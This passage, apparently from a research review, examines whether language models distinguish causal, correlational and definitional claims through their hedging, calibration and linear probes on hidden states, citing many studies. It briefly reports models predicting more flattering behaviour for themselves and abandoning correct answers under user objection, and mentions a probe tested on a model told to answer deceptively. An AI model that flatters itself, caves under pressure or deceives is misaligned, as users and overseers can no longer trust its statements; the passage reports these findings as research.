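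Models seem to know even less about their general tendencies. For *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models and model variants to predict their behaviour in nine evaluations. One of these measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. The researchers correlated each model's predictions with its measured behaviour:

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
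|---|---|
| The model on itself, given only a description | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, given the exact questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |

The models' descriptions of themselves were thus mostly descriptions of AI assistants in general, but more flattering. Where a high rate would be harmful, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A model's prediction that it would keep a sound causal judgement under pressure is therefore weak evidence that it would.

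This finding applies only partly to claim types. A tendency shows up across many conversations, and Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single step of the model's processing represents it. But the type of a single claim might be represented while the model writes the sentence, even if its later answers don't reflect it. None of these studies tested models' reports about claim type, so we don't know whether models have privileged access to it.

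Changing the input is a more direct way to find out what a model relied on. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two options, such as drugs that differed in efficacy, safety and two other attributes, and name the attribute that had mattered most. They also inferred the most important attribute from the pattern of each model's earlier choices. The named and inferred attributes matched 61% of the time. When a model scored each attribute's importance separately in a new conversation, its scores agreed with the inferred attribute equally often, so naming the reason along with the choice gave no advantage.

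The researchers then took 314 cases in which the stated and inferred attributes differed and removed one or the other from the description. Removing the inferred attribute changed the choice in 59% of cases, while removing the stated one changed it in 36%. A tester could check causal wording the same way. If a model writes that a drug "reduces" deaths and justifies the verb by saying the study was a randomized trial, the tester can change only the trial to a survey and see whether the verb changes.

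## Hedging and stated confidence

If a tester changes the evidence from a trial to a survey, a model might keep its causal verb and add a hedge (a word or phrase that weakens a claim), writing that the drug "probably reduces" deaths. This is still a causal claim. The survey supports the claim that "deaths were rarer among patients who took the drug", which the model could state without a hedge.

Confidence and claim type vary independently, so every combination is possible:

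| | Sure | Unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | "A fever is a raised body temperature" | "I think 'pyrexia' is just another word for fever" |
| Correlational | "Fever after a stroke goes with worse recovery" | "Coffee drinkers are probably more likely to smoke" |
| Causal | "Flu causes fever" | "Preventing fever after a stroke might improve recovery" |

Each doubt in the last column needs a different check. A medical dictionary would settle the first and a survey the second, but the third needs an experiment or a good substitute for one. A reader who sees only "probably" or "might" learns that something is in doubt, but not what evidence would resolve it.

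### Two meanings of "may"

When a leaflet warns that aspirin "may cause stomach bleeding", "may" makes the causal claim weaker: the bleeding happens only to some people. Elsewhere "may" expresses doubt about whether there is any effect. Adding "but it may turn out that it never does" makes sense if the writer has that doubt, but it contradicts the leaflet. The "conditional causal" label for medical conclusions covers both uses.

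*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) mentions a real example of this confusion. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified processed meat as a Group 1 carcinogen. The classification concerns whether something can cause cancer, not how much it raises the risk. The announcement caused widespread alarm, largely because it did not make this distinction clear.

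The ambiguity also makes "may" hard to score. When the word expresses doubt, "this cream may cause a rash" is almost impossible to refute, so a model can avoid errors by adding "may" to every claim without getting any better at judging them.

### Calibration, overall and by type

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of such claims that turn out correct. Imagine a model that makes 200 claims and says it is 80% sure of each:

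| Type of claim | Claims | True | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlational | 100 | 95 | 95% |
| Causal | 100 | 65 | 65% |
| All | 200 | 160 | 80% |

Researchers often summarise calibration as the expected calibration error. They group claims by stated confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. All 200 claims here fall into one group with a gap of zero, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. If we separate the two types, the error is

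0.5 × |80% − 95%| + 0.5 × |80% − 65%| = 15 percentage points.

The model is underconfident about correlations and overconfident about causes, and these errors cancel out in an overall score. Such a score could also hide the overconfidence about direct causal links that Kumar and colleagues found.

### Comparing a model's words with its own confidence

A model can also be wrong but sincere, so some researchers compare its words with its own confidence and leave the truth aside. They usually estimate that confidence by asking the same question many times. In the procedure that Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, adopted, the model first answers a question, and the researchers then collect further answers to it. A second model checks whether each further answer contradicts the first. If 5 of 20 do, the estimated confidence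 is

1 − 5/20 = 0.75.

This works for questions such as the date of a battle, but it could miss a change in claim type. "Fever worsens recovery" and "fever predicts worse recovery" don't contradict each other. A model that wrote each of them half the time would get a confidence of 1 for both, even though only half of its answers made the causal claim.

Liu and Cohan used the estimates to test whether models use hedges consistently by their own standard. A model might write "perhaps" when it is nearly sure. This would mislead readers at first, but they could learn what the word meant if the model always used it that way. Liu and Cohan therefore averaged the confidence of all the sentences where a model used a given hedge, for 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They treated the absence of a hedge as another hedge.

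A hedge's average on one part of a question set predicted the model's confidence in sentences from the rest of that set fairly well, with a mean error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When the researchers applied the average to a different set, the error was 0.12 to 0.29.

The hedges also differed little from one another. Liu and Cohan measured their spread within each set of questions by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It ranged from 0.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.29 for Llama 3.1 8B. If the mean confidence were 0.8, for example, a coefficient of 0.2 would give a standard deviation of 0.16, so most hedges would lie between about 0.64 and 0.96. For 12 of the 13 models, the same hedge varied more from one set of questions to another than different hedges did within a set. A reader may therefore learn more about such a model's confidence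 from the subject of the question than from the choice between "probably" and "possibly".

Liu and Cohan told four models that they had good access to their own uncertainty, a kind of prompt that earlier research had found brings models' hedging closer to human usage. In all four, the hedges became harder to tell apart. Llama 3.1 8B's coefficient fell from 0.29 to 0.13.

### Do models at least rank their hedges consistently?

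Two studies seem to disagree about whether models keep their hedges in a consistent order across sets of questions. Liu and Cohan found that most models kept roughly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.68 or more (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) found an average correlation of only 0.21 for seven models on seven sets of questions, on subjects such as arithmetic, medicine and law. Their best model reached 0.37.

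The second study measured something different. Its "confidence" for a hedge is the share of answers containing the hedge that are correct, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time counts as unconfident there and as confident in the 2026 study. But a simpler difference may matter more. The 2025 study counted only answers that contained an expression of confidence. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, most of their correlations fell sharply too:

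| Model | Including unhedged sentences | Hedges only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |

Apart from Qwen3-1.7B, the results for these models are similar to the 2025 results. The models distinguish hedged claims from unhedged ones fairly reliably, but they don't reliably distinguish one hedge from another.

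The studies also differ on how closely a model's accuracy is related to how stable its order of hedges is. In the 2025 data, more accurate models kept a more stable order, with a correlation of 0.75, though seven models are a small sample. The correlation was weaker in 2026 (0.33), and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the least stable order of all 13 models. In both studies, a hedge's average confidence shifted less between subjects in stronger models.

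Liu and colleagues also compared hedges with stated percentages. On new questions from the same set, the average calibration error was 8 percentage points for hedges and 17 for percentages. On questions from other sets, the error for hedges rose to 18. The method gave hedges an advantage, because the researchers set the value of each hedge from the model's past accuracy but took the percentages at face value.

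Hedges rarely marked answers with an accuracy below 10%, which has been counted as a serious failure. This seems unfair, because most of the questions were yes-or-no or multiple-choice, and a model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time.

Neither study sorted answers by claim type. If "probably" reflects different levels of confidence in arithmetic and in law, it might also do so in definitional and causal claims, but this has not been tested.

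### Putting a given probability into words

A model may hedge poorly because it misjudges its own confidence or because it chooses the wrong words. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues removed the first problem by supplying the probabilities. They gave nine models 100 estimates of the chance of an event, such as a flood or a case of cancer, as if from a forecasting program. For each estimate, the models picked one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how uncertain the forecast was.

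How likely an event is and how precise the forecast is are separate questions, like the two meanings of "may". Estimates that all lie close to 10% describe an unlikely event precisely. Estimates scattered between 0% and 30% may describe an equally unlikely event, but less precisely.

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored from 0 to 1 how closely a model's phrases rose and fell with the numbers. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood and always gave the same reply to the same input. Its phrases were also close to the probabilities that experts assign to them, with an average error of 8 percentage points. For uncertainty, it scored only 0.37, and no model exceeded 0.40. Models mostly chose moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain", whatever the numbers were. Stating in the prompt where the estimates peaked and how concentrated they were did not improve the scores, so the researchers conclude that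 the models' difficulty lies in choosing the words.

The uncertainty scores probably make the models look worse than they are. Even the vaguest forecasts were quite precise. When the most likely value was 45%, the estimates had a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points in the vaguest case and 1.6 in the most precise. "Completely uncertain" describes neither case, yet a model lost points for leaving any of the seven phrases unused. When the researchers scored uncertainty by the variance of the estimates, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

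When given a likelihood as a number, GPT-5.4 chooses phrases in a nearly perfect order, which seems at odds with the studies of models' own hedges. Liu and Cohan did not test GPT-5.4, but they found a fairly narrow spread of hedges (0.16) in the earlier GPT-5. Strong models may therefore be limited more by access to their own confidence than by vocabulary, though the two experiments differ in too many ways to establish that.

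### Hedges in essays by people and models

*Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compares hedges in 225 argumentative texts. Experts wrote 75 and other people wrote 75, all before ChatGPT's release. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the remaining 75 on the experts' topics.

Bakhshi separates "genuine" markers of uncertainty, such as "may" or "some studies suggest", from "performed hesitancy", which includes general remarks about how complex a matter is. The table gives the number of each per 100 sentences:

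| | Experts | Other people | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Genuine" markers | 28 | 18 | 24 |
| "Performed" hesitancy | 6 | 6 | 11 |

The models also left the question open at the end of 24% of their texts, compared with 3% for experts and 8% for other people. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite research in which models hedged little because they favoured decisive answers, whereas Bakhshi's models used more "genuine" markers than the non-experts did. This difference may be because Bakhshi told the models to engage honestly with uncertainty and acknowledge a counterargument. Bakhshi suspects that asking for honesty reduced performed hesitancy, but the request could just as well have produced it.

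The labels also call for caution, because a language model assigned them and Bakhshi did not formally compare them with human coders' labels. "Genuine" describes the form of a hedge, not the writer's reasons for it. "Sleep loss may impair memory" counts as genuine whether the writer has read the experiments or added "may" out of habit. The study therefore shows that models hedge in a different style from people, and perhaps less informatively, but it does not show that their hedges fit the evidence less well.

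### Naming the source of the doubt

The studies so far concern how much uncertainty a model expresses. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, tested whether models can name the source of that uncertainty, which is closer to reporting a claim's type. Their benchmark, UA-Bench, has over 3,500 questions. For each one, a model must answer, say that the question is ambiguous or incomplete ("data uncertain"), or say that the question has an answer but the model can't work it out ("model uncertain"). Earlier benchmarks also label kinds of unanswerable question, such as those with false premises, but in UA-Bench the right response to a clear, complete question depends on the model, because "model uncertain" is correct only if that model would otherwise get the question wrong.

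Models sometimes mistake missing information in a question for a limit in their own ability, and sometimes do the reverse. One problem gives Marissa's output of chocolates as a fraction of Ruiz's but omits Ruiz's output, so the requested combined total can't be calculated. Models often introduced symbols for the unknown amounts and then attributed the missing values to their own inability to find them. Another question, about which joke somebody removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008, has a definite answer, but models that didn't know it often called the question vague.

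The table gives F1 scores for five of the 18 models. The last row is a calculation for an imaginary program that calls every question flawed:

| Model | Knowledge: flawed question | Knowledge: own limits | Reasoning: flawed question | Reasoning: own limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 67% | 83% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 67% | 82% | 81% |
| GPT-5 mini | 70% | 49% | 60% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 29% | 58% | 71% |
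| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning mode | 70% | 4% | 73% | 25% |
| Always "flawed question" | 67% | 0% | 67% | 0% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that models recognise flawed questions reasonably well but struggle to recognise their own limits. The last row weakens the first half of that conclusion. The scoring gives equal weight to the flawed questions and the sound ones that a model fails. The imaginary program calls all of them flawed, so its recall is 100% and its precision is 50%. The resulting F1 of 67% is nearly as good as Qwen3-8B's 70% on knowledge questions. The scores of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o on reasoning problems are much better evidence that models can recognise flawed questions, because these two models did well on both labels.

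A low score for "own limits" is also ambiguous, because the model may have attributed its failure to the question or confidently given a wrong answer. On reasoning problems, the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B scored 85%, and the version trained to reason at length scored 0%. Ren and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason treat every problem as having a solution and attribute their failures to the question. But GPT-5 mini, which also reasons at length, has the best score.

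The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, only on mathematical problems, rewarding it for correct answers and for correctly naming the source of its uncertainty. Its score for recognising its own limits rose from 23% to 54% on reasoning problems and from 8% to 21% on knowledge questions, with no loss of accuracy. When they instead trained the same model only on answerable problems, its score for flawed reasoning problems fell from 69% to 21%. This gives some support to the idea that later training can stop a model from expressing a distinction it could express before, although the training here rewarded correct answers rather than the preferences of human raters.

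Many causal claims are uncertain because the available evidence doesn't settle them, and UA-Bench does not separate this kind of uncertainty from others. For example, the question "Does preventing fever improve recovery after a stroke?" is clear, but even a better-informed model couldn't settle it because the trials are inconclusive. A test of claim types would need one label for missing evidence and another for answers that depend on a convention.

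### Belief, knowledge and fact

A sentence can also be about what someone believes, true or not. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 15 models could separate belief, knowledge and fact, using 13 tasks. The version published in November 2025 covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), the newer models, from GPT-4o onwards, correctly judged about 91% of both true and false statements. But they were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's belief ("I believe that...") when it was false than when it was true, and often corrected the user instead. For a third person's beliefs ("Mary believes that..."), accuracy was only 1.6% lower when the belief was false.

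The gap between "I" and "Mary" suggests that these models can distinguish a belief from a fact. The gap may arise because "I believe that" is also a common hedge. Somebody who says "I believe the shop closes at six" is usually talking about the shop. A model that reads the phrase this way will treat a false belief as a hesitant factual claim and correct it. The correction is often helpful, but it is a mistake when the user has asked about the belief, as a psychiatrist might.

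The benchmark by Suzgun and colleagues mixes statements about the meanings of words with empirical ones, so its overall scores don't show whether models treat the two differently.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, treats calibration as part of honesty. Claude should base its uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning, even if that means disagreeing with official scientific bodies, and should not convey beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has". The section on honesty does not mention the difference between causal and correlational claims.

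Two of Anthropic's other rules are indirectly relevant to the difference. The company asks Claude not to create false impressions through technically true statements or misleading implicature. That would arguably rule out telling a worried coffee drinker only that "coffee drinkers get more cancer" if smoking explains the pattern. Anthropic also allows Claude to answer within a framework "whose presumption is clear from context", such as when it explains what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot can predict anything. By the same reasoning, on a ward where everybody uses 37.5 °C as the threshold for fever, a model could call 37.8 °C a fever without naming the threshold. The rule offers less help with recognising when the user has a different framework in mind.

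OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which listed "Express uncertainty" as a default behaviour in 2024 (OpenAI, *Introducing the Model Spec*). The second version included this as a guideline, along with stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions when appropriate, according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The rule about assumptions is more relevant to framework-dependent claims. The October 2025 version describes expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the impact of a model's errors (OpenAI, 2025). Judging by their names, these rules cover how sure a model is and what it assumes, not whether it is asserting a cause or an association.

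*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests that OpenAI has since begun using to measure compliance with its Model Spec. A test that checked only for expressed uncertainty would pass "fever probably harms stroke patients" even if the model's only evidence for this causal claim was a survey.

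## Causal questions read from a model's internal states

A model's hidden states could encode a distinction that its output doesn't express, and tests of its wording would miss it. Researchers look for such cases by training linear probes (simple classifiers) on the hidden states and comparing the probes' predictions with the model's answers. Two studies from 2026 did this with causal questions, and in both the probe did better than the model.

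### When the evidence contradicts common sense

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, took yes-or-no questions from CLadder, the benchmark of causal calculations. They chose 80 items in which the evidence in the prompt contradicts common sense, for example by describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. The procedure was as follows:

1. They ran the model on each prompt and recorded the hidden state at the last token, just before the answer.
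2. They trained a probe on other items, whose evidence agrees with common sense, and applied it unchanged to the 80 items.
3. They took as the model's answer whichever of "yes" and "no" it gave the higher probability as the next word.

They tested nine open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The probe was right at least 96.9% of the time for every model, while the models' own answers were right between 35% and 52.5% of the time. Six of the nine are shown here:

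| Model | Probe correct | Answers correct | Answered "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 99.4% | 47.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.4% | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.4% | 52.5% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 99.4% | 48.7% | 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 97.5% | 47.5% | 100% |

Ding and Zhang interpret the gap as a failure of expression, in which the hidden state contains the answer that the evidence supports but the model gives the common-sense one. Preference training can't be the whole cause, because the version of Qwen2.5 7B without instruction training showed the same gap (99.4% against 48.7%).

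Ding and Zhang also tested whether a probe could score well just by recognising which cause and effect a question mentions. They gave each cause-effect pair a random label and trained new probes on those labels. These probes averaged between 64% and 69%, at least 30 percentage points below the real ones. The paper gives two different accounts of how the best layer was chosen for each model, but this matters little because the probes still scored at least 91.9% at two layers fixed in advance. When Ding and Zhang fed the intermediate hidden states straight into the model's own output step, the results were little better than chance (50% to 58%), so the probe was detecting something that the output step could not yet use.

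### A bias towards "yes"

Two of the models in the table answered "yes" to everything. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, studied a similar case in logic. They gave Qwen3 0.6B 1,200 proposed conclusions, half of them invalid, and it accepted every one. A probe nevertheless separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. (The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen valid conclusion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen invalid one, so 0.5 is chance.)

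The model's output contained most of this information too. The model always scored "yes" above "no", but the margin was wider when the conclusion was valid, and it separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.89. Requiring a wider margin before counting an answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. Much of what looks like hidden knowledge may therefore be present in the output scores but obscured by a badly placed threshold, which researchers can detect without a probe.

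This could explain the models that always answered "yes" to Ding and Zhang's questions, but it can't fully explain Qwen2.5 7B, which answered "yes" 56 times and "no" 24 times. The correct answer was "yes" for 38 items and "no" for 42. If the model's scores had ranked the items perfectly and only the threshold had been wrong, all 24 "no" answers and 38 of the "yes" answers would have been correct. That would be 62 out of 80, but the model got only 40 right.

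### What the paired questions test

It is less clear what the probe learned to recognise. Ding and Zhang paired each question with one that has the opposite answer, but they describe the pairs in two ways. In one description, the prompts differ by a word or two that reverses the evidence, such as "prevent" instead of "cause". In the other, the evidence stays the same and the question swaps cause and effect, so "Does smoking cause lung cancer?" becomes "Does lung cancer cause smoking?" They report 80 forward and 80 reverse questions in the appendix, so the main experiment apparently used the second kind.

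Reversing the question doesn't necessarily make the evidence conflict with common sense. In a world where smoking prevents lung cancer, the influence still runs from smoking to cancer, as it does in ours. A probe could also succeed by checking whether the question mentions the two things in the same order as the story. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the label partly coincides with the question's format.

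The probe and the models also seem to have been tested on different questions, so some of the gap between their scores may come from comparing two tasks. The probe's scores of 96.9% and 99.4% are impossible on 80 questions, because each question is worth 1.25 percentage points. They match 155 and 159 out of 160, so Ding and Zhang apparently scored the probe on both questions in each pair. Exactly half of the correct answers should then be "yes", but for the questions the models answered, they report that share as 47.5%, or 38 of 80.

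In a follow-up with one set of stories, Qwen2.5 7B answered "Did c cause e?" correctly 26% of the time, but chose correctly between "c → e" and "e → c" 99% of the time. Although the correct arrow was apparently always option A, a preference for A can't fully explain the gap, because the model was right only 37.5% of the time when A was "Yes, c causes e" and B was "No". Ding and Zhang conclude that the model has the direction but fails to put it into words. However, some of the "no" answers may have been reasonable, because someone who reads that smoking prevents cancer should choose the arrow from smoking to cancer and still deny that smoking causes cancer.

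The experiment that comes closest to testing the difference between causal and correlational claims used simpler prompts. In an early version, the probe for Qwen2.5 14B wrongly detected a direct causal link in all 20 cases where two things had a common cause, and in 11 of 20 where they were only correlated. Ding and Zhang then wrote six new kinds of prompt, with 24 examples of each, and trained the probe on such prompts. The probe made no mistakes, and neither did the model, which answered "yes" to all 48 direct links and "no" to the other 96 cases. Because both scores were perfect, this control shows no gap between the probe and the model's answers, although Ding and Zhang say the gap survives it. The result is still encouraging, because it shows that a mid-sized model can identify whether plainly worded evidence describes a direct cause or only a correlation.

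This success did not hold across prompts. When the prompts used several phrasings, the model's answers were only 37.5% correct on one version of the correlation-only case, and the probe was only 16.7% correct. In another test, Ding and Zhang left two kinds of prompt out of the probe's training. On one of these, the probe was right only 8.3% of the time although the model's answers were all correct, so a probe can also miss what a model can express. Similarly, each probe for the original questions scored at least 95% on the phrasing it was trained on, but the average on four other phrasings was 67%, and some scores were no better than chance.

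### Erasing, shifting and replacing the hidden state

Ding and Zhang tested whether Qwen2.5 7B uses the information by changing its hidden states at the last layer. They found the direction along which the states of paired questions differed most, and removed that component from 30 pairs. The difference between the model's next-word probabilities for the two questions in a pair then fell by 96%, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. Removing a direction fitted to nonsense questions reduced it by 32%, and removing a random direction had almost no effect.

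The direction clearly affects the output, but this is not very surprising, because the model computes its next-word probabilities directly from the last layer. Removing the main difference between two states there should make the probabilities similar. The comparison with LEACE is more informative. LEACE is designed to remove all the information a linear probe could use to predict the label, yet it reduced the difference by only 22%. This suggests that most of what separated the model's answers was not that information.

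Next, Ding and Zhang tried to flip answers by changing only a state's position along the direction. They moved it to the average for common-sense items and, in one condition, well beyond that. Accuracy changed by at most 2.5 percentage points. With 80 items, the margin of error was about 11 points either way, so a small effect is possible, but moving a state along the direction doesn't reliably flip answers.

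For 42 items that the model had answered wrongly, they then replaced the whole last-layer state with the state from a common-sense question that it had answered correctly, usually one with the same type of causal graph. This corrected 24 of the 42. Using states from randomly chosen items corrected 13, and adding the average difference between the two groups corrected 8.

Ding and Zhang take this as evidence that the full state contains enough causal information to correct more than half of the errors. But the state was replaced after the last layer, where only the conversion into word probabilities remains, so the model should give the other question's answer. In that case, the 24 successes show little more than that 24 of the copied answers happened to be the ones needed. Replacing the state at an earlier layer would be a better test, because the model would still have to combine it with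 the rest of the prompt.

### The same evidence for two questions

Kong and Li (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, designed their pairs more carefully. Both prompts in a pair contain identical evidence about the same study but ask about different causal claims. The possible labels are "favors", "challenges", "unresolved" and "wrong target" (the evidence is about something else).

In one pair, researchers want to know whether smart meters reduce electricity use. They can't force people to install a meter, so they send reminder letters to randomly chosen households and use the letters to estimate the meters' effect. This works only if the letters change electricity use solely through the meters. The evidence is that the letters also contained energy-saving tips and reduced electricity use by 4.6% among households that couldn't install a meter.

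One question is whether the letters work only through the meters and not through the tips. The correct label is "challenges", because the letters had an effect where no meter was possible. The other question is whether the letters affect electricity use by creating pressure on landlords to renovate. The correct label is "wrong target", because the result doesn't test that route. A model that reacts only to unfavorable evidence would answer "challenges" both times, so Kong and Li count a pair as recovered only if both labels are right.

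They wrote 49 such pairs, covering nine kinds of evidence. Two reviewers who worked separately agreed on 95 of the 98 labels. The probe learned from 144 other questions, using the hidden state at the end of the prompt in the second-to-last layer. Balanced accuracy is the average share correct across the three labels that occur in the test:

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Pairs recovered |
|---|---|---|
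| Probe on Qwen2.5 7B | 0.659 | 21 |
| Probe on Qwen3 8B | 0.658 | 21 |
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.654 | 18 |
| Classifier trained on Qwen2.5's scores for the four options | 0.545 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5's highest-scoring option | 0.434 | 4 |
| Best classifier using only the text | 0.368 | 4 |

Random guessing among four labels would recover about 49/16 ≈ 3 pairs, so the text classifiers and the model's own choice of option did little better than chance. The probe recovered no pairs when Kong and Li removed the evidence from the prompt. It still recovered 21 when they trained it without any examples of the kind of evidence being tested, so it is unlikely to have learned only a familiar pattern for each kind.

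The hidden state therefore contains information about whether a given piece of evidence bears on a given claim, which is needed to decide whether a causal verb is warranted. The signal is modest, though, since the probes missed more than half of the pairs. The comparison also favours the probe, which could use 3,584 numbers per question, while the classifier based on answer scores had only four. And because the prompt asked for a single letter without explanation, the model's low score may be a poor guide to how it would do after reasoning in writing.

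### Readable without being used

Kong and Li state that their result does not show a model uses the information when it generates text. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* likewise places probe results on the lowest level of Pearl's hierarchy, association. A probe on one layer may predict a model's behaviour because something else in an earlier layer affects both that layer and the behaviour. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that later layers may never use the information a probe detects, and that a sufficiently flexible probe can score well by exploiting noise.

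Some probes may detect only the format of a prompt. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to identify which of three types of reasoning a problem required, and it was right 100% of the time. But each type came from a different benchmark, and a probe trained to identify the benchmark was also always right. When they removed information about the benchmark and the format from the hidden states, accuracy fell to chance. That drop was inevitable because the benchmark and the reasoning type coincided exactly. Neither the perfect score nor the drop shows whether the model represents the three types separately. Ding and Zhang's forward and reverse questions have a milder version of this problem, and Kong and Li's shared evidence largely avoids it.

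The way researchers fit a probe can also lead it to features that the model ignores. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied probes that predict a number, such as a person's birth year. If we describe the hidden states by uncorrelated directions, the probe gives each direction the weight

w = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Suppose that one direction has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 0.4, and another has a variance of 0.01 and a covariance of 0.001 that is just noise. Without a penalty, both get a weight of 0.1. If λ/n is 1, the weights become 0.08 and about 0.001, so the penalty nearly eliminates the noisy direction.

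Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B by taking the model's hidden state for one person and replacing its component along the probe's direction with the component for another person. If the model uses that direction, its prediction should move towards the other person's decade of birth. With the unpenalised probe, the error stayed at 13.7, the same as with no replacement. With a suitable penalty, it fell to 7.1, even though this probe fitted the birth years in its training data less well. Both studies of causal questions penalised large weights and used classification probes, which this theory doesn't cover, so the fault may not affect them. However, neither study chose its penalty by testing the effect on the model's output.

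Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a truthfulness probe in Gemma 2 9B while the model was under instructions to answer deceptively. They split the hidden state into thousands of features and ranked them by how closely they matched the probe's direction and, separately, by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top features. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only on the probe list and 1% for random ones. The contrast was smaller on statements that the researchers had not used to choose the features (12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%, respectively). Even so, the probe's direction was a poor guide to what the model was using.

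A probe can also read information best at a layer where changing the hidden state has no effect on the output. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a probe read a conversation partner's expertise best at layer 8, but changes to the hidden state began to affect the output only near layer 36. The study used one model and 28 base conversations, so the pattern may not be general. It is still a reason to test interventions at several layers. Ding and Zhang intervened only at the last layer, though their probe for Qwen2.5 7B worked best at layer 8.

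### Claims the model is writing

Both studies of causal questions examine a hidden state after the model has read a question and before it answers. Neither tests whether a hidden state can be used to tell if a sentence the model is writing makes a causal claim or only a correlational one.

*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) comes somewhat closer, because its probes were applied to statements rather than questions. In 22 open models, the probes predicted the strength of evidence for medical claims on a four-level scale with a median AUC of 0.72, while the grades the models stated when asked were no better than chance. However, the signal was largely in the wording and did not carry over to other medical topics or grading systems. The grades came from different sources, with nearly all the weakest from a single database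 of trial reports, so a probe could do fairly well by recognising the style. The study also tested claims given to the models rather than claims they had written.

A direct test could have a model summarise trials and surveys and record its hidden state as it writes each finding. A state recorded just before "reduces" or "is associated with" would probably reveal the coming verb, so classifying those claims correctly from the hidden state would be weak evidence that the model distinguishes the types. Sentences whose type is ambiguous, such as "fever worsens the outlook after a stroke", would be more useful. The tester could ask the model which type of claim it meant, train a probe to predict the answers from the hidden states for some of the sentences, and test it on the rest. To test whether the model uses the distinction, the tester could then change the hidden state while the model writes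 and check whether the next sentence recommends treating the fever.

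## Definitional and empirical truth in a model's internal states

A hidden state could also encode whether a claim is definitional or empirical. Researchers don't seem to have trained a probe to tell these two types apart, but many have tested whether hidden states encode a statement's truth. Some used both definitional statements, such as "a triangle has three sides", and empirical ones, such as "water boils at 100 °C at sea level".

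### Truth as a direction

If a hidden state had only two numbers, we could plot it as a point on paper. Suppose the points for true statements lay mostly on the right and those for false statements mostly on the left. The truth direction would then run from left to right, and a statement's score would be its position along that direction. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but a linear probe works the same way, because its weights define a direction.

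Studies of truth directions usually report the AUROC (also called the AUC). If three true statements score 5, 4 and 1, and three false ones score 3, 2 and 0, the true statement scores higher in 7 of the 9 true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5. A value near 0 means the probe separates the statements almost perfectly but with the labels reversed.

A probe can score well from wording alone. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how well simple classifiers could predict whether a statement was true from short sequences of letters and words, without using a language model. The classifiers were right at least 97% of the time on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, so a probe's high score on those statements shows little about the model.

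Transfer to a different kind of statement is more informative. A text classifier trained on the number comparisons was right only 49% of the time on Spanish–English translations. Probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had trained on the hidden states of two Llama 2 models were right 97% of the time on the same task. Garg expresses this as a share of the possible improvement over the text classifier:

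(0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49) = 0.94.

A number comparison is true because of what the number words mean, and a translation is correct because of the conventions of two languages. These probes apparently detected something common to true statements of both kinds.

### Five kinds of truth

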